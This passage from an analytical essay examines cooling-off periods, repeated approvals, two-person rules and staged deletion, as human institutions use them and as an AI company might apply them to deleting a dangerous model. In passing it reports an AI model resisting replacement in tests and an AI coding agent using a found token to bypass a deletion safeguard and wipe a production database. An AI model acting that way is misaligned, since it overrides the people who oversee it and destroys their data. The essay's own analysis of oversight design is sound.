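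In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game in pairs for 10 euros. Half of the responders answered as soon as they saw the offer. The others spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire after seeing the offer, then answered. Nobody accepted an offer of 1 euro without the delay, but 66% did with it. For offers of 2 euros, acceptance rose from 16% to 75%. These percentages are based on few people, because each group had only 42 pairs and many received higher offers, but the difference for low offers as a whole is too large to put down to chance.

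*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a larger version run online with 1,250 participants and a 24-hour pause. Responders made a decision, learned only then that they could revise it, and received an email a day later inviting them to do so. When players competed for lottery prizes of 500 euros, rejections of an 8–2 split fell from 27.7% to 20.5%, a net change of eight people out of 112. When they played for a few euros in cash, rejections fell from 42.6% to 39.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people think the stakes are high.

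The one-day delay had surprisingly little effect compared with the ten-minute one. One possible reason is that responders in the online experiment had committed themselves before the pause, while Grimm and Mengel's had not. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to reverse a decision they have already made. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, a board would gain more by waiting before its first vote than after it. Directors could hear the case for deletion one day and vote the next, with the model locked up in between.

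Calmer decisions are not always better, because people who might reject an unfair offer in anger are harder to exploit. In Grimm and Mengel's data, proposers would have earned most by offering 1 euro to responders who had to wait, but 5 euros to responders who answered at once. Similarly, managers who expect directors to calm down after every incident have less reason to prevent the next one.

### Eighty days without a strike

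The Taft-Hartley disputes are closer to boardroom decisions, because the parties are organisations with leaders, advisers and a lot to lose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969) covers all 29 disputes in which presidents used the procedure between 1947 and 1968. Strikes occurred in 24 of them, and the government sought an injunction in 23 of those. The parties settled 13 of these 23 disputes during the 80-day cooling-off period and three afterwards without another strike. They settled the other seven only after a strike that followed the injunction, and six of those involved dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts.

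The injunctions may not explain all of this seemingly fair success rate, because many strikes end without a court order and nobody knows how many of these disputes would have ended within 80 days anyway. The injunctions did reliably halt strikes, failing only in the coal dispute of 1949–50, so they achieved the immediate aim of keeping essential industries running.

These cooling-off periods did little to soften positions before the formal vote. If the parties have not settled after 60 days, the employer makes a final offer and the workers vote on it in a secret ballot. The government held 15 such votes up to 1968. Workers rejected the offer in 12 of them, and the other three produced no official result. At the nuclear laboratory in Oak Ridge in 1948, workers rejected the offer by 771 votes to 26. The court lifted the injunction on June 11, and the two sides reached an agreement four days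 later. A vote on a known date may encourage employers to save their best terms for later and workers to vote no as a show of strength. The same could happen on a board that has scheduled a second vote, with both factions using the interval to recruit support.

The delay also favored employers, because an injunction keeps the business open and takes away the union's main threat. LeRoy and Johnson argue that injunctions seriously harmed several strong unions, notably in steel, longshoring and shipping. They write that in nearly every case these unions lost the strike and also suffered losses in bargaining. A cooling-off period favors whoever prefers the situation that continues while it runs. If a model stays online during the delay, that favors the people who want to keep it online, but if engineers have locked it up, the delay favors those who want it gone.

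### Rushing to act before the delay begins

People who expect a delay may hurry to act before it starts. In 1994, the finance researcher Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained how this could happen in stock markets. Traders who need to sell would normally spread their sales over time. If they think the exchange is about to halt trading, they sell immediately in case they can't sell later, and their sales push the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

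The most famous example is the stock market circuit breaker that China introduced on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the timeline. On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Within seven minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On January 7, the index hit the 5% limit at 9:42 a.m. and the 7% limit at 9:58, about a minute after trading restarted. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day. A spokesman said it had not been the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune, 2016).

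Other causes were also at work. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, points to the end of a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders. It also notes that limits this tight would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer alone. To isolate the effect of the circuit breaker, Jian and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of index futures, contracts that track the index. As the market approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely and traders wanted to trade more. They found no such pattern in a comparison period without circuit breakers, even though the index moved far enough to have triggered a pause. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not rise near the limit, so the magnet effect appeared only in the extreme moves. The four trading days with the circuit breaker also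 provide very little data.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model and market data, except that it does find a sharp rise in volatility near the limit. By contrast, when circuit breakers halted US markets four times in March 2020, traders tended to hold back just before the halts, according to research by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* concludes that the same halts helped to stabilise the market, although volatility rose immediately after trading resumed. So rushing is a risk but not inevitable. Analysts thought that China's limits were too low and too close together, which gave traders who had just been through one halt good reason to fear another.

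A mandatory delay at an AI company could prompt people to act before it starts. If an internal warning at a certain level starts a thirty-day freeze on releases, a team that sees the warning coming may release its model the day before. If every deletion must wait a month, an executive who wants a model gone may have someone delete it before the formal process begins and describe that as routine housekeeping. The incentive to act early is stronger when the delay is more burdensome. A rule can reduce it by covering actions taken in anticipation of the delay and by letting someone outside the team set the exact trigger.

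### Giving notice to the target

Any delay that people know about also gives advance warning to whoever stands to lose from the decision. That may be a product team, a chief executive or perhaps the model itself, since Claude Opus 4 resisted replacement in tests. They could use the time to copy the weights, line up allies on the board, threaten to resign, go to court or talk to reporters, depending on who they are.

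Some of this resistance is useful. A team that knows its model well may be the first to find a flaw in the case against it, and a board that hears only from the accusers will fail to recognize false alarms. It is much harder to justify leaving the target with the means to resist by force or stealth. To allow objections without leaving those means in place, the company can have engineers lock the weights and cut off access before it tells the team about the proposed deletion and hears its arguments. A rule that requires notice before any restriction would warn the target while it still has access.

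Leaks are harder to prevent. Everyone who must be told about a pending deletion might reveal it, and a longer delay gives them more time to do so. Once the news is out, customers may leave before the board has decided, which makes the interim measure more expensive. Thieves would also learn that a copy of the weights still exists and how long it will remain. A company can limit the risk of leaks by telling few people at first, but if it tells too few, it may leave out everyone in a position to challenge the decision.

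### From angry individuals to boards

Most of the evidence for cooling-off periods concerns individuals who are angry, suicidal or under pressure from a salesperson. A board deciding whether to delete a model may be frightened, but its mistakes are at least as likely to come from missing facts or from groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to keep the group in agreement. A week's delay does not fix either problem by itself, and members who spend the week talking only to each other may become more sure of their decision.

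There is little direct evidence on compulsory delays in group decisions. Both bargaining experiments tested people deciding alone. Oechssler and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups were more willing than individuals to accept unequal offers in the ultimatum game. If groups start out less angry, a pause has less anger to remove and would probably affect a board less than a student in a laboratory. The Taft-Hartley disputes involved organisations, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell from them what the delay itself contributed.

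A delay can also make the initial decision worse. The New Daily reported that telemarketers were using the right to cancel to get a quick signature, since a customer who can back out later sees less reason to hesitate now. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* links the problem to reciprocation (the urge to return a favour) and consistency (the urge to stick with a choice already made). Directors might likewise approve a deletion they have doubts about because they can cancel it later, and then find it awkward to cancel.

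For a board, then, the case for delay rests mainly on what someone learns during it. That requires a named person with the authority to test the alarm, guarded access to the locked model, and a date for reporting back. It helps if that person did not raise the alarm or take part in the first discussion. Even a formal inquiry can become perfunctory. The boards that investigated Taft-Hartley disputes took up to 24 days to produce their initial reports in the early years, but according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they finished in less than a day in four of the last five disputes up to 1968.

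## Requiring more than one approval: second votes, legislative readings and two-person rules

A cooling-off period gives directors time to reconsider, but they can let it pass without doing so. Requiring a second approval makes them decide again. Parliaments have long relied on repeated approval, and their experience with hurried laws gives some idea of what it adds.

### What each reading is for

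A bill in the British Parliament normally passes through five stages in the House of Commons and the same five in the House of Lords. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* lists the usual intervals between them.

| Stage | What members do | Usual wait beforehand, Commons | Usual wait beforehand, Lords |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | Receive the bill, without debating it | None | None |
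| Second reading | Debate the principle of the bill | Two weeks | Two clear weekends |
| Committee | Examine and amend it clause by clause | 7–10 days | 14 days |
| Report | Reconsider the amended text and propose further changes | One week | 14 days |
| Third reading | Decide whether to pass the bill as it now stands | None | Three sitting days |

Legislators consider different questions at different stages of a bill. They may support it in principle and then discover in committee that one clause would punish people nobody had in mind. The intervals between stages also give outsiders time to read the text and write to legislators.

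A board considering whether to delete a model would do better to split the decision into stages than to vote five times on the same motion, since it would learn little from repeating the vote. It would first decide whether the danger could justify deletion, then have specialists find out whether outsiders hold copies and whether quarantine would be enough, and then vote on a final plan.

### A second chamber has to be different

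Two chambers with the same majority, leaders and briefing papers would mostly make the same mistakes. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) describes how the British chambers differ. A government usually has a majority in the Commons and controls its timetable. It has neither advantage in the Lords, where members can debate every proposed amendment.

The committee identified six bills that went through the Commons in one day and then through the Lords at the normal pace. One of them became the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which followed a series of attacks on children. The government's timetable gave the Commons until 10 p.m. to debate the principle, until 3 a.m. to examine the clauses and until 4 a.m. to finish everything else. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer, told the committee that the Lords had given the bill exactly the time it deserved.

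Yet the Act is still the standard British example of a bad hurried law. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, blamed poor drafting for a good number of court cases. Lord Baker, who had introduced the bill as Home Secretary, replied that the Act worked well until later amendments weakened the compulsory destruction of dangerous dogs and let owners argue endlessly about breeds. If Fox is right, the Lords failed to correct the Commons' mistakes despite working at their normal speed, possibly because they began with a text the Commons had already approved and the government had publicly defended.

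Two bodies that really differ may also take a long time to agree. In 2005, the UK government needed a new terrorism law by a fixed date, and the Commons and the Lords sent the bill back and forth during a 36-hour sitting. Each chamber considered it five times after its third reading in the Lords. An AI company that requires two bodies to agree has to decide what happens to the model until they do.

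### Sweden puts an election between the votes

To amend the constitution, Sweden's single-chamber parliament, the Riksdag, must adopt the same text twice, with a general election between the two votes. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that there should be time to reflect and think through the consequences. The election also lets voters take a position, according to the Riksdag's *The Constitution*.

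Because the wording must be identical at the second vote, the new members can only accept or reject the text. This prevents late additions, but it also means that errors can't be corrected at that stage.

The interval between votes can be short. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) records that it first approved a constitutional right to abortion on May 20, 2026, and confirmed it on November 11, less than six months later. The same amendment widened the scope for revoking citizenship and restricting criminal associations. Another amendment, to protect the courts and make the constitution harder to change, took thirteen months. The same election fell between the two votes on each amendment, which probably matters more than the number of days because an election can change which members vote.

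From April 2027, an amendment to Sweden's constitution will need the support of at least half of all members of the Riksdag at the first vote and two thirds at the second. The Riksdag's record of the second vote on this change, *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026), shows that the Sweden Democrats opposed it. At least 243 of the 349 members voted in favour, so it would have met the new two-thirds requirement. The higher threshold makes the second vote harder to pass even if few members have changed since the first. Some constitutions also raise the threshold for renewing emergency powers.

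A company can approximate the effect of an election between two votes by giving the second vote to a body with different members, such as an oversight trust, since no election will replace its directors while a dangerous model is in quarantine. The second body should also have a different source of information, because members who rely on the executives who briefed the board will tend to reach the board's conclusion.

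### When parliaments cut the intervals

British governments sometimes ask Parliament to pass a bill quickly. The bill still goes through every stage, but the intervals shrink to days or hours, so fast-tracked laws are a rough test of how much the time between votes matters. The Constitution Committee listed more than 30 of them over about 20 years, and David Miers, a law professor, estimated that they made up under 5% of all bills.

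People outside Parliament lost the most when it passed bills very quickly. The Clerk of the House of Commons told the committee that, in the most extreme cases, their ability to comment was "in practice non-existent". The Law Society, which represents solicitors, said it could normally suggest improvements to a bill but could not do so when Parliament moved that fast.

Rushed laws also included provisions that had little to do with the emergency. After a bomb killed people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, in August 1998, Parliament passed a terrorism law in two days. Its main provision let courts convict people of belonging to a banned organisation on the word of a senior police officer. By 2009, the chief prosecutors for England and Wales and for Northern Ireland could not identify any case that had relied on it.

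Tony Blair, the prime minister, said at the time that the government was taking the opportunity to enact "long-held plans" on conspiracy to commit crimes abroad. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the committee that officials find the temptation to add such extras to an emergency bill "nearly irresistible". Similarly, a boardroom faction could add a rival's dismissal to an emergency motion about a model.

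People claim that haste produces bad laws with more confidence than the evidence supports. The Law Society called rushed laws "invariably bad", but its witness, Steven Durno, could name only one that had proved unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act. Baroness Royall, then Leader of the House of Lords, thought that some fast-tracked laws had been very good. It is also difficult to compare rushed laws fairly with others, because governments tend to hurry over subjects that are hard to legislate on at any speed, such as terrorism and failing banks.

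A few weeks may be enough to get useful advice. In 2008, Britain's highest court ruled that anonymous witnesses had made a trial unfair, which put other convictions at risk. A new law was in force about six weeks later. The government consulted the Law Society, which felt that it had influenced the text, and Durno called the process "an ideal model". But the human rights group JUSTICE called the law "poorly drafted and misconceived".

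The emergency was more urgent in April 2025, when the Chinese owners of British Steel were about to shut its blast furnaces in Scunthorpe. Blast furnaces are very hard to restart once cold, so Parliament met on a Saturday to let ministers take control. Ghazi recounts in *Anything but Ironclad* that the government published the bill less than two hours before the debates, which took under three hours in the Commons and under four in the Lords.

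Several peers had drafted amendments to put an end date on the new powers or require regular reports, but they settled for ministers' promises to keep Parliament informed. The Lords passed the bill unamended, and it became law the same day, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of debates.

The government had good reason to hurry, because the furnaces could have been lost permanently if the bill had followed a normal timetable, but that does not explain why it left its promises out of the bill's text. According to Hansard, Baroness Laing, a member of the Constitution Committee, complained that ministers had failed to address two of the questions that the committee wants answered before the Lords approve a fast-tracked bill.

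Emergency procedures can also become routine. Parliament expedited 15 bills on Northern Ireland between 1995 and 2009, according to the Institute for Government. The Lords Constitution Committee eventually called the practice "constitutionally unacceptable", according to *Lords committee regrets ‘constitutionally unacceptable’ fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation* in Scottish Legal News. Eric Metcalfe of JUSTICE told the 2009 inquiry that he knew of no fast-track request that Parliament had refused in the previous 20 or 30 years. If the executives who want a model deleted can also declare the emergency that cancels the board's second vote, the board may rarely hold one.

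### How much a second vote filters out

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising decisions when people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project must win approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one person's approval is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies, but also fewer good ones.

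The two executives in the earlier example, who would each approve 20% of wrong acts and 90% of right ones, formed a hierarchy and judged independently.

Suppose instead that their decisions have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they judge independently and 1 if they always agree. If each approves a certain kind of act with probability a, the chance that both approve is

a² + ρ · a(1 − a)

To see why, suppose the second person copies the first in a fraction ρ of cases and judges independently in the rest. Both people approve with probability a in the copied cases and a² in the others. The overall chance of approval is ρ · a + (1 − ρ) · a², which is the same formula rearranged.

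| Rule | Approves a wrong act | Approves a right act |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 90% |
| Both must agree, independent (ρ = 0) | 4% | 81% |
| Both must agree, ρ = 0.5 | 12% | 85.5% |
| Both must agree, ρ = 0.9 | 18.4% | 89.1% |
| Either can approve, independent | 36% | 99% |

When two approvals have a correlation of 0.9, requiring both stops barely more wrong acts than requiring one. A second vote by the same people on the same facts is likely to be highly correlated with the first, so it adds little protection.

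A second approval also blocks few right acts. If each person approves an act with probability a, and their judgments have correlation ρ, the share of all proposed acts that the first person approves and the second stops is a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). With independent judgments, the second person stops 16 in every 100 wrong acts and 9 in every 100 right ones. At a correlation of 0.5, both numbers fall by half. But correlation does not shorten the interval between the votes, so a dangerous model can still do harm while the board waits.

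Correlation may also be higher for wrong acts than for right ones. Directors who have read the same faulty test report will all make the same mistake, while directors who have read a correct report may still disagree about costs. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 when the act is wrong and 0.2 when it is right. The second vote then stops 1.6 in every 100 wrong acts but 7.2 in every 100 right ones, which is worse than a random veto.

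The stakes determine whether an independent second vote is worth requiring. In the earlier deletion example, the danger had a 70% chance of being real, and a mistaken deletion meant a loss of 100. The second vote prevents a mistaken deletion with probability 0.3 × 0.16, or 4.8%, which reduces the expected loss by 4.8. It also blocks a justified deletion with probability 0.7 × 0.09, or 6.3%.

The requirement is therefore worthwhile only if a blocked deletion leads to less than about 76 units of harm, even ignoring any harm between the votes. A contained model that does 0.5 units of harm a day would reach that total in about five months, and an uncontained one that does 10 a day would reach it in just over a week.

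By contrast, either of two people should be able to order a halt alone, because a mistaken halt usually does much less harm. Together they will order 99% of the warranted halts and 36% of the unwarranted ones. A company can tolerate that many unwarranted halts if most of them end within hours.

A board that wants a second vote can make it more independent by bringing in people who missed the first discussion, showing them the raw test results before the memo that summarises them, and having them record their views before they learn how anyone else voted.

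### Two people in a missile launch centre

Under the two-person rule, American nuclear forces require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a land-based missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time.

The two-person rule protects against accidents and against a single officer who wants to steal, sabotage or launch a weapon. The president alone can order a launch, and before carrying it out the officers check that the order is authentic, not whether launching would be wise. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

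Two engineers carrying out a board's order to delete a model would be in much the same position as the officers. They could confirm that the board had passed the motion and that they had the right file, which would help prevent a forged instruction or a typing mistake from destroying a model that nobody had voted to delete. But they could not tell whether the board had panicked, and if they had the right to refuse a genuine order, they could overrule the board without having been appointed to do so.

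Repeated board votes have the opposite weakness, since they don't stop an angry employee who has access to the weights. A company that worries about both bad decisions and rogue employees needs one check on the decision and another on its execution.

### Spare approvers

If a rule requires approval from two particular people, approval can't be given whenever either is ill or on a plane. If each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are reachable only 81% of the time. The usual remedy is a "k of n" rule, under which any k people from a group of n can approve. If any two of three people can approve, the chance of reaching enough of them rises to 97.2%.

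The extra person also creates more pairs who could conspire. The table assumes that each approver has a 1% chance of being corrupt, again independently of the others.

| Approvals required | Enough approvers reachable | Enough approvers corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.001% |

Requiring approval from two of three people instead of two of two triples a very small risk of abuse but removes most of the risk that nobody can act. Requiring three of five lowers both risks compared with two of two, but the company then has to vet, train and brief five people. These benefits shrink if one event can affect all the approvers, such as a network failure cutting them off or an outsider bribing the whole team.

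Having spare approvers can improve decisions, as well as making it more likely that enough people are available to make them. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that each extra evaluation has a cost. With the error rates from the earlier example, a committee that needs two votes out of three approves 10.4% of wrong acts and 97.2% of right ones. It makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single decider, whereas requiring two votes out of two reduces wrong approvals but rejects more right acts.

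The improvement again depends on the members judging independently. If all three share one opinion half the time, the figures become 15.2% and 93.6%. Both figures are still better than one person's, so a company that can find three competent approvers has little reason to rely instead on two who must both agree.

The number of approvals required should depend on the act. A halt should usually need only one, with enough people on the list of approvers that someone is always awake. A company can require more approvals for a deletion if the model is already contained, because failing to reach an approver would delay the deletion without releasing the model.

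### How extra approvers can weaken a check

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

- **Common-mode error:** one failure can defeat the whole system, and each addition creates another possible source of it. A new guard might be working for the attackers.
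- **Social shirking:** guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully themselves.
- **Overcompensation:** managers who feel safer may take more risks elsewhere, which uses up the protection they have added.

Adding guards raises the chance that at least one is a traitor. If each guard has an independent 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance is 9.6% for a force of ten and 18.2% for a force of twenty. More guards also make it easier to stop an attack from outside, so the best number depends on which threat is greater. A two-person rule helps against insiders because one traitor cannot act alone, but only if the second person really checks what the first is doing.

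Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms by simulating a simple security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of them. Common-mode error could make the system less secure, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows that such effects are possible but does not measure their size at a real plant.

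Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepted that guard numbers need careful thought and added further ways that more guards could do harm, such as making guards feel less valued as members of a team. But he pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that none of this rules out a substantial benefit from more guards. Likewise, a company can still add approvers, but it should find out whether each one examines the evidence.

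Directors who expect to vote twice may become less careful, which can cancel out the whole benefit of the second vote. Suppose each approves 35% of wrong acts instead of 20%. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, about 24% of wrong acts pass both votes, compared with 20% for one careful vote. Such shirking is especially likely with a second signature if signing takes a few seconds and refusing means a long argument with a superior.

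To limit shirking, a company can give each approver a different task. One might confirm that the test results are genuine, while another looks for copies of the weights outside the company. If each has to write down what they checked, someone can later tell who didn't do their task. Drills with a deliberate error in the paperwork would show whether approvers notice it.

### What AI companies require

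AI developers have adopted two-person rules mainly to prevent theft. In July 2026, Anthropic said that it protects its models with two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. RAND, an American research organisation, recommended in a 2024 report that developers keep copies of model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. Both measures make it harder for one employee to steal a model.

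A rule about access to weights does not automatically cover deleting them. Anthropic's public summary of its safety commitments includes no requirement that a second person approve deleting weights or ordering a halt. The company may have unpublished rules on these points, but outsiders cannot hold it to them.

The summary does provide for regular review of decisions to carry on. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months that explain whether it will continue developing and deploying its models given the dangers. It shares them with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that helps choose the board. Receiving a report is a much weaker check than having to approve it, and the company's scaling policy requires approval from both bodies only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from rivals.

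In that case, requiring two approvals makes it harder to proceed with something dangerous. Requiring them to delete a model would instead protect something valuable, while requiring them to halt a model would protect one that might be doing harm. A company that extended its two-party controls to every action on a model would therefore make it harder to stop one in an emergency. A better rule would require a second person's approval for acts such as deletion but let any authorised member of staff order a halt alone, even if restarting the model then takes more than one approval.

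## Staged execution: putting the step that cannot be undone last

If a company lets one employee halt a model but requires several people to approve deleting it, it has already split a drastic decision in two. Staged execution splits the decision into more steps. The people in charge start with the ones they can easily reverse, watch what happens after each, and delete the model only if nothing they have seen changes their minds.

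### The procedure

1. List the separate steps that the decision involves.
2. Put them in order, from the easiest to undo to the hardest.
3. Save whatever a reversal would need, and check that the reversal works.
4. Give each step a test for going further, a time limit, and a named person who can stop or reverse it.
5. Start with the mildest step that contains the danger, even if that means skipping others.
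6. When the time limit arrives, or earlier if the evidence is clear, go further, stay put or go back.
7. Take the final step only after observing the effects of the earlier ones and deciding again to go ahead.

The step that cannot be undone comes last, but the first step should depend on the danger. An engineer who sees a thief copying a model's weights should not begin by limiting how many questions each customer can ask, because that would not stop the copying.

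Each step has a maximum duration while the model can still do harm, because engineers should soon replace a mild step that isn't working with a stronger one. Once they have contained the model, each step has a minimum duration instead, because there is little to gain by hurrying.

Each stage offers another chance to discover a mistake. If deleting the model would be wrong, and stage i has a chance qᵢ of exposing this when the earlier stages have not, then the overall chance of finding out in time is

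q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

If three stages have chances of 10%, 40% and 20%, the combined chance is about 57%. A stage in which nobody could learn anything adds delay without raising this figure.

### Six steps for a dangerous model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways for a developer to restrict a model already in use, from blocking individual users and capping requests to removing the model from the market and destroying it. The paper presents these as options to combine, but most of them can also be ordered from mildest to most severe.

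Suppose a company learns that its model has been helping criminals break into hospital networks, sometimes by carrying out part of the attack itself. The times in this plan are illustrative.

| Step | Time limit | Go further if | Go back if | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit use: cap requests and block questions about breaking into networks | At most 1 hour | Attackers get around the limits | A faulty filter caused the alarm | Safety engineer on duty |
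| Withdraw tools: the model can write answers but cannot browse, run code or send messages | At most 4 hours | Written answers alone still help attackers | The attacks relied on one tool, and engineers have fixed it | Safety engineer on duty |
| Suspend access for everyone except a few testers | At most 3 days | Testers reproduce the behaviour | Testers cannot reproduce it and can explain the alarm | Head of safety and a second approver |
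| Quarantine the weights | At least 30 days | Repairs fail, and the risk of theft outweighs the value of keeping the model | A repaired version passes independent tests | The board, on independent advice |
| Reduce the copies to two, in separate vaults | At least 30 days | Nobody has found a need for the model, and the board votes again to delete it | Investigators or researchers need it | The board, on independent advice |
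| Destroy the last two copies | None | | | Nobody |

The first four steps reduce the danger of someone running the model. The last two reduce only the danger that remains while the weights sit in storage, so they call for a different kind of evidence. An alarming test result is a good reason to lock the weights away, but a weak reason to destroy them unless the company also has grounds to doubt that the storage is secure, such as an attempted theft or a warning about an attacker it cannot keep out.

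Reducing the number of copies lowers the risk of theft while keeping the decision reversible. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen during the wait, the chance that at least one is stolen is 9.6% with ten copies and 2% with two. Keeping only one copy would halve the risk to 1%, but a single disk failure could then destroy the model before the board had decided whether to delete it. If each copy also has an independent 1% chance of accidental loss, keeping a second copy cuts the chance of losing the model from 1% to 0.01%.

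A lack of incidents during a stage is easy to misread. If attacks stop after engineers withdraw the model's tools, the attackers may have given up or may be waiting for the tools to return. A month without incidents in quarantine is evidence that the containment works, but not that the model is safe. Restoring access should therefore depend on an explanation of the original alarm or a tested repair. Access should return in steps, first for testers, then for customers with the model's tools disabled, and then for customers with the tools enabled and a cap on requests.

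The suspension will probably be the hardest step, because customers depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products relied on either. They recommend arranging substitutes in advance for customers such as emergency services. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a developer decides against leaving access open to trusted customers because attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

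### Disabling a key before destroying it

Cloud services already stage the deletion of encryption keys. Destroying a key makes the data encrypted with it permanently unreadable, even if the encrypted files survive. A company that had encrypted every copy of a model's weights under one key could use this staged process to delete the model.

When a customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, schedules a key for deletion, the key stops working immediately and a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default) begins. The customer can cancel the deletion before the period ends, but after that nobody can recover the key.

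The wait is useful mainly because the key is already disabled. AWS does not record how many files a key has locked, so customers must infer from past use what still depends on it. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a warning screen that shows when each key was last used, but customers may still overlook a program that needs the key only twice a year. If that program runs during the wait, it fails, and a complaint or an alarm alerts the customer while the key can still be restored. If the key kept working until it was deleted, the first failure would come too late to restore it.

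The wait is more likely to reveal a forgotten use if that use is frequent. If a program needs the key once every T days and the wait lasts t days, the chance of a failure during the wait is t/T, and a failure is certain if t is longer than T. A seven-day wait has about a 23% chance of exposing a monthly payroll program, while a 30-day wait is sure to expose it. But a 30-day wait has only an 8% chance of exposing a program that runs once a year, and the same applies to a quarantined model that researchers use for an annual comparison.

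Some dependencies stay hidden however long the wait. Many programs use the main key only to unlock a second key, which they then use for daily work. Once a program has unlocked its second key, it runs normally until it needs the main one again. AWS also warns about key pairs, in which a public key encrypts messages and a private key decrypts them. After the private key is gone, people who hold the public key can keep sending messages without seeing an error, but nobody will ever be able to read them. Similarly, a customer running its own copy of a model would not notice when the developer suspended the original.

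Extra copies also complicate the final step. If a customer has replicated a key in several regions, AWS starts the waiting period for the primary key only after the last replica is gone. In one type of storage, backups can preserve the key even after it is deleted. An AI company should likewise account for the other copies of a model before starting the final waiting period, and search its backups before announcing that the model no longer exists.

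### Deletion by another route

A waiting period protects only against actions taken through the routes it covers. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours.

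Railway, the company hosting the database, already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website. But the agent found an access token on a disk and used it to send its command through a programming interface that deleted data immediately, as Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to every deletion. An AI company with a careful procedure for deleting weights would need to enforce it on a storage engineer's clean-up script too.

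A recoverable option also does little good if the permanent one is just as easy to choose. In April 2022, engineers at the software company Atlassian ran a script that could either mark customers' sites for deletion or delete them permanently. They used the permanent mode with the wrong list and deleted the sites of about 400 customers, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. Backups survived, but Atlassian had also deleted some customers' contact details, which made them harder to reach and prevented them from filing support requests in the usual way. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions and was preparing a mandatory delay. A staged deletion is safer if the restoration tools and contact list are stored where the deletion cannot affect them.

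### Compound and Beanstalk

Two financial services failed in opposite ways because they put their delays in the wrong places. Both ran on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement. Their code held users' money, and owners of special tokens could vote to change the code. Services like these often have a time lock, which delays an approved change for a fixed period.

Compound, a lending service, rewarded its users with a token called COMP. On September 29, 2021, an update called Proposal 62 took effect with a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Compound (2021) reported that token holders had approved the update by 729,781 votes to none. The usual votes and waiting periods had not caught the bug, and they also delayed the fix.

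Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that first developed the service, said that nobody had controls to disable the payout and that any change would take seven days, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug* lists the stages as two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day time lock. The delay was meant to prevent anyone from ramming through malicious code, according to Blockworks.

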